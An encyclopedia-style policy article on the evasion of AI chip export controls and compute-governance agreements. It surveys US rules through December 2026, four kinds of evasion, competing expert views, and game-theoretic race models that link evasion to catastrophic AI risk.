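# Evasion of AI chip export controls and compute agreements, and its effect on catastrophic risk

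## Chip export controls, AI agreements and what counts as evading them

AI chip export controls are laws that ban the sale of certain processors to certain countries or require a licence for it. The United States has applied them to China since October 2022. A compute-governance agreement is a pledge or treaty by which companies or states limit large-scale AI training or open it to inspection. Many such agreements have been proposed, but very few exist. Smugglers and their customers already evade the export controls, and anyone who drafts an agreement has to assume that some party will try to evade it too. Experts disagree about how evasion affects the chance of an AI catastrophe, an event in which AI systems kill on a mass scale or permanently escape human control.

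### Why governments try to control compute

Training a frontier model, one at or near the highest level of general capability at a given date, takes data, algorithms and compute, which here means the computing power of specialised chips in data centres. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and an engineer who changes jobs can take an algorithm along from memory. Compute is easier to track because it requires a great many physical chips. Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3.1 model in 2024 on up to 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the leading developers have since built far larger clusters. An installation of that size needs a building, enough power for a town and a very large purchase order, so analysts can count its chips. The H100 has become the standard unit for comparing computing power, and analysts express mixed stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s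 with the same computing power.

Few firms can supply the hardware. Nvidia designs most of it, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all of the most advanced chips, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that TSMC depends on. A government with power over any of these firms can cut off a buyer abroad. Control of compute is also concentrated. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, estimate that the United States and China together control roughly nine-tenths of the compute behind frontier models, so an agreement between the two governments could in principle cover most of it.

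A fixed compute threshold restricts AI capabilities less each year, because better algorithms and newer chips reduce the hardware that a given capability requires.

### The US controls from 2022 to 2026

The October 2022 rule required a licence for chips that combined high processing speed with fast links to other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which kept most of the processing speed but had slower links, and sold them lawfully in China. In October 2023 the Commerce Department removed the link speed criterion and controlled chips by their processing performance and their performance per unit of chip area, which brought both chips under the controls. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had far less processing power but large, fast memory, making it better suited to running AI models than to training them. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 also needed a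 licence, and sales stopped. In July it said that it would grant the licences.

In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a tiered worldwide licensing system that also covered some model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). No replacement followed, and for eighteen months exporters could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied.

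In December 2025, the US government announced that it would also allow exports to China of the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, according to Kozlowskyj's *AI Chip Smuggling* (2026). Licences followed in May 2026, but there were few orders. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that H200 sales in China brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He attributed the "paucity of orders" to China's effort to build its own chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Chinese firms therefore hardly use their lawful route to fairly modern chips, while smugglers have moved the newer B200, which China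 cannot buy under licence.

All of these measures concern hardware, apart from the Diffusion Rule's provisions on weights. In June 2026 the Commerce Department applied export control law to the use of a running model, which export controls had barely covered until then. Someone who queries a model over a network receives only its answers, not chips or weights. The department's directive required one company, Anthropic, to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everybody. Woodward and Rogoyski say that the models' reported ability to find critical software vulnerabilities prompted the order.

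### What is law in December 2026, and what is still a bill

The most important recent change concerns remote access, which means using chips in another country over a network, usually by renting them from a cloud company. A rule in force since 19 November 2026 requires a licence to export advanced chips anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule regulates the chips that a cloud company rents out, but not the rental contract itself. It continues to apply after the chips are exported, so a data centre that later takes on such customers can need a licence too.

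"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100-equivalents, about a twentieth of the cluster that Meta used for Llama 3.1. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. The same rule adds licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, except for buyers headquartered in the US. It also formally repeals most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

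The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers these controls. BIS (2026) said in its press release that the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to circumvent existing restrictions. The interim rule is open to public comment until 19 January 2027, and its terms may change.

Congress is considering several further measures, and writers often misstate their progress. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to equip advanced chips with a way to show whether they have been diverted, such as location checks. Kozlowskyj writes in the summary of an article that Congress approved the act on 26 March 2026, but in the body that it was cleared for a vote of the full House. Roll Call reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 to send the bill to the full House. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security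 Act*, quotes the committee's text, which would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement.

In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export control measures to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress nearly always passes. The measures were the Chip Security Act; the AI Overwatch Act, which would let Congress review and block chip sales to countries of concern; and the MATCH Act, which would press allied countries to stop selling chipmaking equipment to Chinese manufacturers and extend US controls to the firms of allies that refused. By mid-October, the full House had passed its version of the defence bill and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On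 3 December, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026), which cites Politico. On 9 December, the South Korean newspaper 부산일보 reported in *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026) that the bill included three semiconductor measures and exempted Samsung's and SK's existing Chinese factories from the new equipment controls. The House's 8 December text, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), did not yet have a bill number, and none of the three measures was law at that point.

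The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. It was not among the measures that lawmakers attached to the defence bill in July. The act would add remote access to the export control statute. The November rule covers much of the same activity, but it is a regulation, so a later administration could withdraw it without Congress's approval.

### What companies and states have agreed to

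Six companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's preferred term for AI) of 29 September 2026: SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord is voluntary, and its four commitments had no dates until December. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company has until 31 December to form an internal team that monitors model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and to "aim" to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The published commitments also don't limit compute or require companies to declare it, so the accord is a compute-governance agreement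 only in a very loose sense. It could help outsiders learn what each company is training if the auditors ask and are allowed to share the answer.

The United States and China agreed on an AI dialogue during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in late September. A Chinese commerce ministry spokesperson said the two countries had already held a first exchange on AI within their trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The governments also agreed on a channel for alerting each other to AI incidents, but *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody had said what would count as one. The White House announced that the next exchange would take place "by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council said "in November 2026" (ChinaTechNews.com, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026).

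It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. Trump and Xi did meet in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Bessent said on television afterwards that they had reached an understanding that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The dialogue's agenda was modest. Bessent had spoken of sharing good practice on testing models before release, and *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the dialogue includes no commitment to slow development.

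No binding agreement between states limits the training of AI models. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit compute. A binding limit on training does not appear close. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that, in Shenzhen, Trump opposed global regulation of AI while Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on safety.

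### Four acts that people call evasion

Circumvention means getting round a rule, either by breaking it or by defeating its purpose lawfully. The word covers at least four acts, which differ in who, if anyone, has done wrong.

Illegal diversion, a crime under US law, moves chips out of the legal supply chain to a buyer who is not allowed to have them. In March 2026, authorities arrested a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro Computer and two colleagues. They are charged with using false documents to send servers with Nvidia chips to China through Taiwan and south-east Asia. Evidence of how many chips have reached China this way comes from court records and statistical estimates.

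A lawful workaround gives a buyer all or most of the benefit of a controlled chip without an offence. Buying the H800 was one until October 2023. Kozlowskyj mentions another: Chinese firms operating in the United States can buy chips there that nobody may ship to them in China. Remote access was the largest workaround, and whether it counts as lawful depends heavily on the date. In October 2026, exporters and cloud companies widely treated renting chips in, say, Malaysia to a Chinese company as lawful. Since 19 November, new chips above the threshold have needed a licence for the same arrangement. The legal status of earlier deployments is also disputed, and Morrison Foerster calls the new rule's assertions about it "contestable". An estimate of "evasion" that adds rented chips to smuggled ones combines crime with what was ordinary commerce at the time.

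Breaking a voluntary pledge is a separate case. If a signatory of the White House accord has not hired an auditor by New Year's Day, it has broken its pledge but has not broken the law. It may face embarrassment or worse relations with the administration, but it does not need to hide anything.

Secretly breaching a treaty would be the gravest of these acts, though no such treaty currently exists. A state would accept a limit on training and then exceed it using undeclared compute, meaning chips or data centres missing from the records inspectors rely on. Several published plans for a pause in AI development are designed mainly around this danger.

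A party to an agreement has promised to follow it and has received the other side's restraint in return, whereas a country targeted by export controls has made no such promise. China openly objects to the controls, and its government has said that the bills in Congress "would severely undermine the international economic and trade order". If a Chinese laboratory trains a model on smuggled chips, the smugglers have broken American law, but China has not broken a promise to the United States.

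The smuggling record is good evidence that people can move and hide advanced chips, but much weaker evidence about whether a government would cheat on a limit it had chosen to accept. Nor does it show by itself that Beijing directs the trade. Exposed smuggling tends to lead to arrests and tighter rules, whereas an exposed treaty breach could end the treaty, because each side agreed to limits in return for the other side's restraint.

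### Two routes from evasion to catastrophe

Evasion could raise the risk of catastrophe by speeding up a race. Extra chips help a developer or country that is behind in capability catch up with the leader, and a leader who sees the gap closing may release models sooner and test them less. ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve US leadership, though his remark concerned competition with China in general. Smuggled or rented chips would have this effect only if they added real capability, the leader noticed, and the leader responded by cutting safety work instead of buying more chips or lobbying for stricter controls.

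Evasion could also weaken oversight, because a regulator, an inspector or a rival government can ask about the safety of a training run only if it knows about the run. Someone can use an unrecorded cluster to train a dangerous model without any outside check, even if the cluster is too small to alter the AI race.

Some forms of evasion mainly affect the race or mainly affect oversight, while others affect both. Renting chips abroad gives a follower more compute but leaves a cloud company with a customer file, so it affects the race more than oversight. A company that quietly drops its auditor gains no chips, but outsiders see less of what it does. Smuggled chips can do harm in both ways. So could a secret breach of a treaty, with the added danger that the other side would have slowed down because it believed its rival had too.

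## Four views of how evasion affects risk

Writers on AI policy disagree about how much either route matters. Some worry mainly about the race and others about oversight. A third group thinks evasion changes little, and a fourth, made up of some critics of the controls, sees it as a by-product of a rivalry that the controls make worse. Few of these writers discuss evasion directly, so readers have to infer their views from what they say about chips, racing and regulation.

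### A smaller lead leaves less time for safety

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, put this case in an interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk in early 2025. He said that he still worried about a race. But if the United States and China were evenly matched at every stage, both would have good reason to keep pushing, and opponents of any American safety law could object that China would jump ahead. Amodei called that objection "absolutely correct". A country with a margin can spend part of it on making its own systems safe and still be in front afterwards. It can get that margin by speeding up or by holding its rival back, and speeding up uses the time it wanted for being careful. Applied to evasion, the argument runs:

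1. Advanced chips are the main thing a government can withhold to keep a follower behind.
2. Evasion brings the follower enough of them to narrow the gap.
3. A leader with a wide margin spends some of it on safety, and a leader with a narrow margin spends less.
4. The safety work that the leader skips would have made a catastrophe less likely.

Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, stated the first premise, calling access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) argues that the United States and its allies must stay ahead of authoritarian governments. According to Punjab Kesari's *AI Leadership Race*, the paper's favourable scenario includes a crackdown on illicit access to compute. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories that the controls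 hold back, so it has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

This argument applies to legally sold chips as well as smuggled ones. Amodei also opposed the licensed sale of H200s, which he compared to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea" in Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The number of chips matters a great deal, though. He told ChinaTalk that he expected some smuggling and that the controls could still prevent much larger acquisitions. In the short run, he was less worried about chips that Chinese firms rent from Western cloud companies, because the provider can cut off access at once, whereas a company that owns enough chips can keep training new models.

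Critics mostly attack the idea that a leader would use its lead to work on safety. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) respond to a 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner recommended that the United States build a healthy lead and "cash in" parts of it for safety work. They object that he took Washington's interest in safety for granted, while the Trump administration has pursued dominance and shown little concern for alignment, meaning whether AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. They also object that he assumed China would wait while the United States pulled away, when it might attack first.

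Even a large American lead over China gives an American laboratory no time to spare if its American competitors are close behind. Amodei's answer was that one law can bind all the American companies at once. The argument therefore depends on such a law, or something that works like one, but the White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. If American developers tested their models no more carefully when China was far behind than when it was close, smuggling that narrows the lead would do little to reduce safety.

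### Training moves out of regulators' sight

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) focuses on where training happens. Belfield imagines national regulators who learn of every frontier training run in advance, an international agency that checks those regulators, and a "Secure Chips Agreement" modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Members would export large quantities of the best chips only to states the agency had found compliant.

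The plan is meant to starve what Belfield calls a "compute haven", a state that hosts AI training without safeguards much as a tax haven hosts money without questions. Other states would have two reasons not to tolerate one. Unsafe or poorly secured systems built there could damage them, and the haven would undercut the rules and the competitiveness of every state that did regulate. The case against evasion follows from this:

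1. The most dangerous systems come from very large training runs on state-of-the-art chips.
2. A regulator who knows about such a run can demand a risk assessment or tests, or stop it.
3. Some states or companies would train without those safeguards if they had the chips.
4. Evasion supplies the chips and keeps the run off the regulator's records.

Even without a race, evasion would also undermine the agreement itself. States accept inspection in return for access to chips, so a state that can get chips on the black market has less reason to let inspectors in. Belfield admits that any such regime encourages smuggling, domestic chipmaking, and training methods that need less compute, but argued in 2024 that diversion was still small and that chips age so fast that an evader has to keep buying. The paper also concedes that its proposals would be much less useful if more compute stops yielding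 better models, if algorithms improve sharply, or if developers learn to spread a training run over many sites.

A critic can accept all that and still doubt that evasion moves chips from a careful regulator to a careless one. Many of the chips go to China, where, according to Lawfare, developers must file their models with the authorities before release. But this is a weaker check than Belfield has in mind. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri 2025) explains that China's 2023 rules cover products offered to the public and focus on content, and that the final version dropped a blanket licensing requirement. A laboratory could train a dangerous model for its own use without triggering these rules.

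American oversight has weakened too. When Belfield wrote, an executive order required US companies to notify the federal government of frontier training runs, but President Trump rescinded it in 2025. If American regulators know less about domestic training, less oversight is lost when a chip is diverted. Belfield's worry would also be less serious if investigators found that most diverted chips were running existing models instead of training new ones.

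### Evasion changes little

Two separate arguments lead to this conclusion. One is about the follower's alternatives:

1. A follower can buy some chips lawfully, make others at home and learn to train with fewer.
2. Those sources do more for its capabilities than evaded chips do.
3. Perfect enforcement would therefore hardly slow it down.

The other is about where danger comes from:

1. How dangerous a system is depends on what it can do and how people use it, far more than on the compute that went into it.
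2. Small, specialised systems can do serious harm on hardware that is easy to obtain.
3. Keeping advanced chips from a rival therefore leaves the likeliest routes to harm open.

Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, make the second argument in full and draw on the first. The "mirage" is the belief that a system's danger depends mainly on the computing power used to build it, so that restricting compute is enough to prevent misuse. They think the belief took hold because it suited the people who write export controls, who can count chips, license shipments and audit data centres but can't easily measure intent. They point to the Ukrainian military, which uses very small models on modest hardware, and to a dataset of Chinese origin made for training a system to pick out radar and missile components on US and allied destroyers. They also cite research in which repurposed drug-discovery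 AI generated large numbers of potentially lethal compounds.

They would instead test for the dangerous ability directly. For example, an evaluator would check whether a system can design a new toxic molecule, rather than whether it can describe a nerve agent. If it could design one on mid-range chips, the Commerce Department would have to change its thresholds.

The examples support the conclusion unevenly. A model that guides drones can change a war, but it is a long way from killing on a mass scale or escaping human control. The chemical example comes closer. Gupta and Reddie write about weapons, and their argument is weakest for loss of control, which on most accounts requires an AI system with broad and very high capability. Large amounts of compute still seem to matter for that capability, and Gupta and Reddie say explicitly that they do not think compute is irrelevant.

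The main example in the argument from alternatives is R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, but it can't show that evaded chips are unimportant until somebody establishes which chips trained it. Gupta and Reddie say that DeepSeek used chips that complied with the export rules. Amodei told ChinaTalk that the company's stock included H100s, and that it must have obtained them by smuggling or through a shell company abroad. He was relying on a report by the analysts SemiAnalysis that DeepSeek had not confirmed.

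In its testimony to the Senate, Anthropic denies that other sources matter more. It would be strong evidence for Anthropic's view if Chinese developers fell further behind whenever enforcement cut off diverted or rented chips, and caught up again when the supply resumed.

### The controls feed the rivalry

Critics of the race between the United States and China see the causes running in the other direction:

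1. A country that loses access to chips stockpiles them, looks for workarounds and builds its own industry.
2. Being denied chips also persuades it that its rival means to race, which gives it a reason to race and to hide its work.
3. Racing and secrecy add more to the risk of catastrophe than the controls take away.
4. Evasion is therefore partly a symptom, and stricter enforcement can aggravate the cause.

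Abiri supplies the first premise in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which argues against the "Regulation Sacrifice", the doctrine that a country should put off regulating AI until it has won the race. Abiri rejects the doctrine's three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that safety rules slow developers enough to matter, and that arriving first brings more security than the haste destroys. Abiri argues that leads don't last because training gets cheaper, companies publish their models and researchers change jobs. Nor do chip controls preserve a lead, in Abiri's view, because Chinese firms responded by stockpiling, using cloud services and learning to get more out of weaker hardware. If that is right, it also undermines Amodei's argument, because a short lead leaves little time for safety work. But Abiri's comparisons of American and Chinese models end in early 2025,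 so they don't establish how durable the lead is now.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who also wrote the 2026 paper with Rendall, give the fullest defence of the second premise in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches the best humans at every cognitive task. They define a country as racing when its main aim is to reach AGI first, which gives it a reason to avoid slowing itself down and to slow its competitors. Chip controls adopted for that aim would count as racing.

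Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum attribute four assumptions to people who favour racing: AGI is feasible soon, it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage (the power to dominate everyone else), a nation's security depends on who gets this advantage, and some rival is already racing or soon will be. They turn these assumptions into a two-player decision matrix and then revise its payoffs in three steps. The payoffs only rank the outcomes and are the same for both players.

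| Outcome for one player | As racers see it | After counting the risks of a race | After doubting the winner's prize | After adding the gains from cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The racers' version is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The first two revisions weaken the dilemma but do not remove it. Racing then does only as well as restraint against a rival who holds back, but it still does better against a rival who races. Only the last revision makes restraint the best response to restraint. The game becomes a stag hunt, in which hunters catch the stag if they all stay at their posts, but one who doubts the others leaves to chase a hare. The case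 against racing therefore depends heavily on cooperation being possible and on each side believing that the other will keep to it.

This is why Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think racing could be self-fulfilling. A country that races signals to its rival that restraint is hopeless. They doubt that a true race is under way, and a report in Lawfare gives that doubt some support. Beijing discouraged its own laboratories from buying the licensed H200, to steer demand towards weaker Chinese chips, whereas a country racing to build the best possible model would have bought the better chip.

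The same episode is a problem for the view that blames the controls. Critics of that view argue that China would behave the same way without the controls, and its drive for self-sufficiency did continue after the United States relaxed one. Years of restrictions may by then have taught Beijing not to rely on American suppliers. But by Abiri's own account, Xi Jinping told officials to seize the high ground in core AI technologies in 2018, well before the October 2022 controls. If a longer and broader relaxation also failed to reduce stockpiling, secrecy or the push for domestic chips, it would be much harder to call evasion a symptom of the controls.

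### Opposing the controls and fearing a secret breach

Several of these positions are compatible. A person can think the chip controls are unwise and still think that cheating on a mutual pause would be very dangerous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum come close to holding both opinions. They reject racing but write that enforcement of an AGI agreement would have to be very strong and perhaps "sensitive to rather small deviations".

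This is because the worst outcome for either player in their matrix is to hold back while its rival races, and a secret breach puts the honest party in that position without its knowledge. Suspicion can do damage even when nobody cheats, because a player who stops trusting the other has reason to race. Evading an export control doesn't exploit a rival's restraint in this way. Like Belfield, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think frontier training may continue to need large clusters, which inspectors can monitor fairly easily.

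Amodei wants stricter controls, but he also signed a July 2026 statement asking the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). In 2025, he told ChinaTalk that he was "relatively skeptical" of cooperation with China but thought it worth trying. People who blame the controls for the rivalry would reply that the controls make such an agreement harder to reach.

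A person's view may also depend on the time period they are considering. Rendall and colleagues expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, on widely available hardware. Someone who agrees could worry a lot about undeclared compute over the next few years and very little after that.

Amodei and those who claim that evasion changes little give opposite answers to the factual question of how much capability chips obtained through evasion provide. His disagreement with those who blame the controls is partly about policy. Both sides could accept that, with the controls in place, a large shipment of smuggled chips narrows the American lead, but they would still disagree about whether to tighten enforcement or to offer looser controls in exchange for an agreement.

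## What mathematical models of races say

Amodei's case for chip controls assumes that a leader takes fewer precautions as its lead shrinks. Economists and political scientists have built models of technology races in which the players' goals determine how many precautions they take, and in some of these models a smaller lead makes the race safer. None of the models includes smuggling or export controls. But evasion can narrow the gap between rivals, add another serious competitor, or change what each competitor knows about the others, and existing models vary each of these factors.

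These models all use game theory. Each player makes the choice that is best for it, given what it expects the others to do. The modeller looks for an equilibrium, which is a set of choices where no player could do better by changing only its own.

### What happens when the gap halves

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, give the simplest version. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI:

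1. Each team has a capability, c, which stands for how fast its talent, money and hardware would let it go if it ignored safety.
2. Each team chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
4. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s. With probability 1 − s it causes a disaster that ruins every team.

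A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that an enmity of 0.4 means a team regards a rival's victory as 40 per cent as bad as a disaster. At 0 a team does not care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

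Suppose that everyone knows everyone's capability, and that the leader is ahead of the follower by a gap, Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can be without tempting the follower to overtake. If the leader's safety is s, the follower can win only by setting its own safety just below s − Δ, and its expected payoff is then about s − Δ. If it accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. These two payoffs are equal when

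s = Δ / e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if the gap Δ is at least as large as the enmity e, and still wins.

If two teams have an enmity of 0.8, and the leader has a capability of 1.0 and the follower 0.6, the gap is 0.4 and the leader's safety is 0.4/0.8, or 0.5. If evasion then brings the follower enough chips to raise its capability to 0.8, the gap halves to 0.2, the leader cuts its safety to 0.25, and the probability of disaster rises from 50 to 75 per cent.

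Armstrong and colleagues do not consider the case where the follower has chips the leader doesn't know about, but we can work it out from their payoffs. A leader that still believes the gap is 0.4 keeps its safety at 0.5 and scores 0.5. The follower can beat that score with a safety level just under 0.3, and it is better off winning that way than losing.

| | No evasion | Evasion the leader knows about | Evasion the leader does not suspect |
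|---|---|---|---|
| Follower's capability | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Actual gap | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Winner | Leader | Leader | Follower |
| Winner's safety level | 0.5 | 0.25 | Just under 0.3 |
| Probability of disaster | 50% | 75% | About 70% |
| Follower's expected payoff | 0.10 | 0.05 | About 0.30 |

Catching up in secret triples the follower's payoff here, while catching up openly harms it, because it still loses and the winner is now more dangerous. A follower that doesn't expect to pass the leader openly therefore has a strong reason to hide its chips, besides avoiding seizure by law enforcement.

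The percentages in the table come from defining the probability of disaster as 1 − s and from capabilities and enmity invented for the example, so they are not forecasts. Capability in the model also cannot be converted into H100-equivalents, because one unit is the speed that a team would gain by dropping from complete safety to none, and nobody has measured that for a real laboratory.

Enmity affects the leader's safety as much as the gap does. With an enmity of 0.2 instead of 0.8, the leader is completely safe at a gap of either 0.4 or 0.2, so the same shipment of chips does not affect its safety. Halving the enmity would cancel the effect of halving the gap. Bova and colleagues study one way to lower enmity, a "windfall clause" under which the winner gives away part of its profits. If the companies valued the recipients' gains as highly as their own, a pledge of half the profits would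 halve the effective enmity and return the leader in the example to a safety level of 0.5.

The result also depends on the assumption that capability is fixed, so a leader under pressure can respond only by cutting safety. A leader that bought more chips first would give up less safety than the formula implies.

### A hostile follower may be safer once it has caught up

In Armstrong and colleagues' model with open capabilities, the follower never builds anything, so all the danger comes from the leader. The working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) lets the follower cause the disaster too, and its results are quite different.

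In one model, two states compete over many periods to deploy a risky technology that would give the winner a decisive advantage. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level each period. In every period, it decides whether to deploy or wait and, if it deploys, which version to use. The most advanced version it can build is the most likely both to win and to cause a disaster, but it can also deploy an older version that it understands better. A state at the highest level can deploy without risk. The winner's payoff is 0, the loser's is −e, and both states get −1 if there is a disaster.

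In one of the examples that Stafford and colleagues plot, a follower on the first level faces a leader on the second. The follower can build only a version that it barely understands, and using it carries an 11 per cent chance of disaster. Once the follower reaches the second level, it knows more than it needs to build an equally powerful version, and the chance falls to 1 per cent.

A follower that could accept losing would wait, but one that dreads the leader's victory deploys its crude version immediately if that version has a fair chance of succeeding. The leader may then take more risks too, to finish before the follower causes a disaster. If the follower catches up, it can compete using the safer version, and the risk to both states falls. Stafford and colleagues compare this to a running race. Runners who are level have too much to lose from being caught cheating, and those far behind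 give up, but a runner who is somewhat behind can win only by cheating.

The formal result depends on the product of enmity and the chance that an attempt with the crude version ends the race. If the product is very low, neither state takes any risk. In a middle range, a tie is more dangerous than a gap, while above an upper threshold the gap is more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues prove this for cases in which the older version is very safe, the newest is moderately risky, and knowledge grows either slowly or quickly. They also assume that the two states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium, which real rivals may fail to do. The pattern mostly holds when they add a third racer or remove the risk-free level of knowledge.

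Evasion could therefore raise or lower risk, depending on how many chips the follower obtains. A follower too weak to gamble is no danger, and Stafford and colleagues note that overall risk is often lowest in that case. A modest flow of smuggled or rented chips might make the follower just strong enough to gamble recklessly. A much larger flow might bring it level with the leader, which could allow it to be careful. On these assumptions, a government that cut the flow by half could leave a hostile rival in the most dangerous position.

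That reading is weak because the follower in the model becomes careful by understanding the technology better, and having more chips does not by itself improve understanding. Stafford and colleagues suggest that hardware, engineers and data probably affect performance and risk in much the same way as knowledge does, but they do not model this. A follower could use extra chips to test its models more thoroughly. If it instead trained a larger model that it understood no better than the last one, it would gain power without the safer option that makes a tie reassuring. Stafford and colleagues also warn against using the result to argue for helping the side that is behind, and think that reducing enmity may work better than adjusting the gap between the two sides.

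The two models differ mainly in who would cause the disaster. Evasion that narrows the gap is a concern if a nervous leader would cut corners, but if a desperate follower would, the main concern is a rival that is behind, hostile and capable enough to try.

### What each side knows about the other

Most evasion is secret, so it changes what rivals know as well as what they have. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, extend the model of Armstrong and colleagues to study this. They keep capability, safety and enmity but no longer let the higher score win for certain. If k is a state's capability minus its safety level, state 1 beats state 2 with probability

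exp(m k₁) / [exp(m k₁) + exp(m k₂)].

The number m is the decisiveness of the race, and the lower it is, the more luck matters. A state with a lead of 0.1 wins about 52 per cent of the time if m is 1, 65 per cent if m is 6 and 88 per cent if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the result approaches that of the original model, in which the state with the higher score always wins.

Emery-Xu and colleagues then compare three cases. In the first, capabilities are *unknown*, and a state does not know even its own, perhaps because nobody can tell what it takes to build the technology. Both states choose the same level of safety, and neither can tell whether it needs to cut corners. In the second, capabilities are *private*, and each state knows only its own. A strong state takes more precautions than a weak one because it will probably win anyway. In the third, capabilities are *public*, and both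 states choose their level of safety based on the gap between their capabilities.

When capabilities are revealed, states that learn they are far apart compete less, because cutting corners would hardly change the result. But states that learn they are close each cut safety to get ahead of the other. Decisiveness (m) determines which effect is larger. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public capabilities are safer than private ones when m is below 6 and more dangerous when it is above 6.

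The reason is that two states that know they are evenly matched respond strongly to m. When a tiny lead settles the race, even a small cut in safety greatly improves a state's odds of winning, so its rival has to match the cut. As m falls and luck matters more, the same cut helps little, and both states quickly restore their precautions. In the private case, a weak state does not know how strong its rival is, and its choice changes much more slowly as m falls. The unknown case is always at least as safe as the private one.

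The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues can be applied to a fully decisive race between two teams with an enmity of 1 and capabilities drawn at random between 0 and 2. The average probability of disaster is zero if capabilities are unknown, 33 per cent if they are private and 42 per cent if they are public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low early in a technology's development and high once the remaining steps are clear. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, so nobody could say how much a given effort would achieve. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk and the American programme was speeding up. If more compute reliably produces a better model, AI is closer to that later stage, and knowing exactly what chips a rival has could be more dangerous than not knowing.

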